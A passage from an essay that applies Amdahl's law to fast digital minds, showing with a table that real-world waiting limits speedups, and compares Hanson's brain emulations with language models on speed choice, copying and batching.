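The essay applies Amdahl's law to such projects, with real-world steps in place of the work that can't be split among processors. Suppose a project needs 90 days of human-speed thought and 10 days of waiting for parts to arrive, cells to grow or customers to reply.

| Speedup | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days |
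| 10× | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days |
| 100× | 22 hours | 10 days | 10.9 days |
| 1,000× | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 10.09 days |
| 1,000,000× | 8 seconds | 10 days | 10.0001 days |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 81 days, the second saves eight days, and the third saves 19 hours. Going from 1,000× to 1,000,000× saves about two hours. Waiting for tests during the translation of Bun was the same problem on a smaller scale.

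A mind that kept running at 1,000× through the 10 days of waiting would experience 27 subjective years. People shut in the room have to endure isolation, but the essay points out that an emulation can stay in contact with the outside world, slow down to human speed or switch to another task. At 1,000×, a mind would need about 112 such projects to stay busy. It would finish far more projects per year, but each one would still take at least 10 days.

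Extra thought can sometimes replace part of the waiting. Suppose that ten more subjective years of analysis would let the researcher skip half of the experiments. At 1,000×, the analysis would take 3.7 days and save 5 days of waiting, so the project would finish in 8.7 days instead of 10.09. The owner would have to decide whether finishing 1.4 days sooner was worth more than 40 times as much thinking.

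### Minds that can be redesigned

In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explains that his forecast assumes emulations are the first cheap form of human-level AI. The forecast also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to change them much. Language models already do some of the work he had in mind for emulations, and their developers can redesign them.

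The arguments that depend on the outside world apply to any kind of mind. A robot arm takes the same time to move, a cell culture to grow and a signal to cross a city whether an emulation or a language model is waiting. Deadlines and rivals also matter in the same way to both. In the project with 10 days of waiting, a language model would gain as little as an emulation from running faster than 100×.

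The arguments based on human habits are weaker. An artificial mind needs no sleep or leisure, so its owner gains nothing by speeding up its rest. It also doesn't have to match the speed of the person it talks to. A language model writes much faster than people speak and does no computing between messages, so talking to a slow partner wastes very few resources. A redesigned mind could use a small, slow part of itself to hold a conversation while the rest worked on something else. If minds don't need to match speeds, Hanson's reason for expecting speeds to cluster largely disappears, though companies may still sell a few standard speeds because a short price list is convenient.

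If a thousand copies of a digital mind could each study a different part of a problem and then merge what they had learned, they would have much of the advantage of a single fast mind without its speed, and there would be less need for one mind to hold a large task. Copies of a language model share everything the model learned in training, but they usually pass on what they learn during a job as text, which the others have to read. Even perfect merging wouldn't help with a proof in which each step depends on the previous one.

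The LessWrong objection favours a few fast minds because each emulation has its own memories to store. For language models it nearly reverses, because copies can share one set of weights, and batching makes it much cheaper to run many slow copies together than one fast copy. Emulations copied from the same person could share hardware in this way only until their experiences changed their synapses.

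If a mind can run at different speeds, its owner can choose a speed for each task. The owner might run it fast during a negotiation, slow it down for routine work and pause it while it waits for a delivery. Emulations could change speed by changing hardware, and some customers already choose between a standard and a fast mode of the same language model.

Owners of minds that can be redesigned can also use extra hardware to make a mind larger or more capable instead of faster. An emulation's owner can do little with more processors except speed it up or copy it. Developers of language models have been able to choose between speed and capability, and for their leading models they seem to have mostly preferred capability and lower costs to speed.
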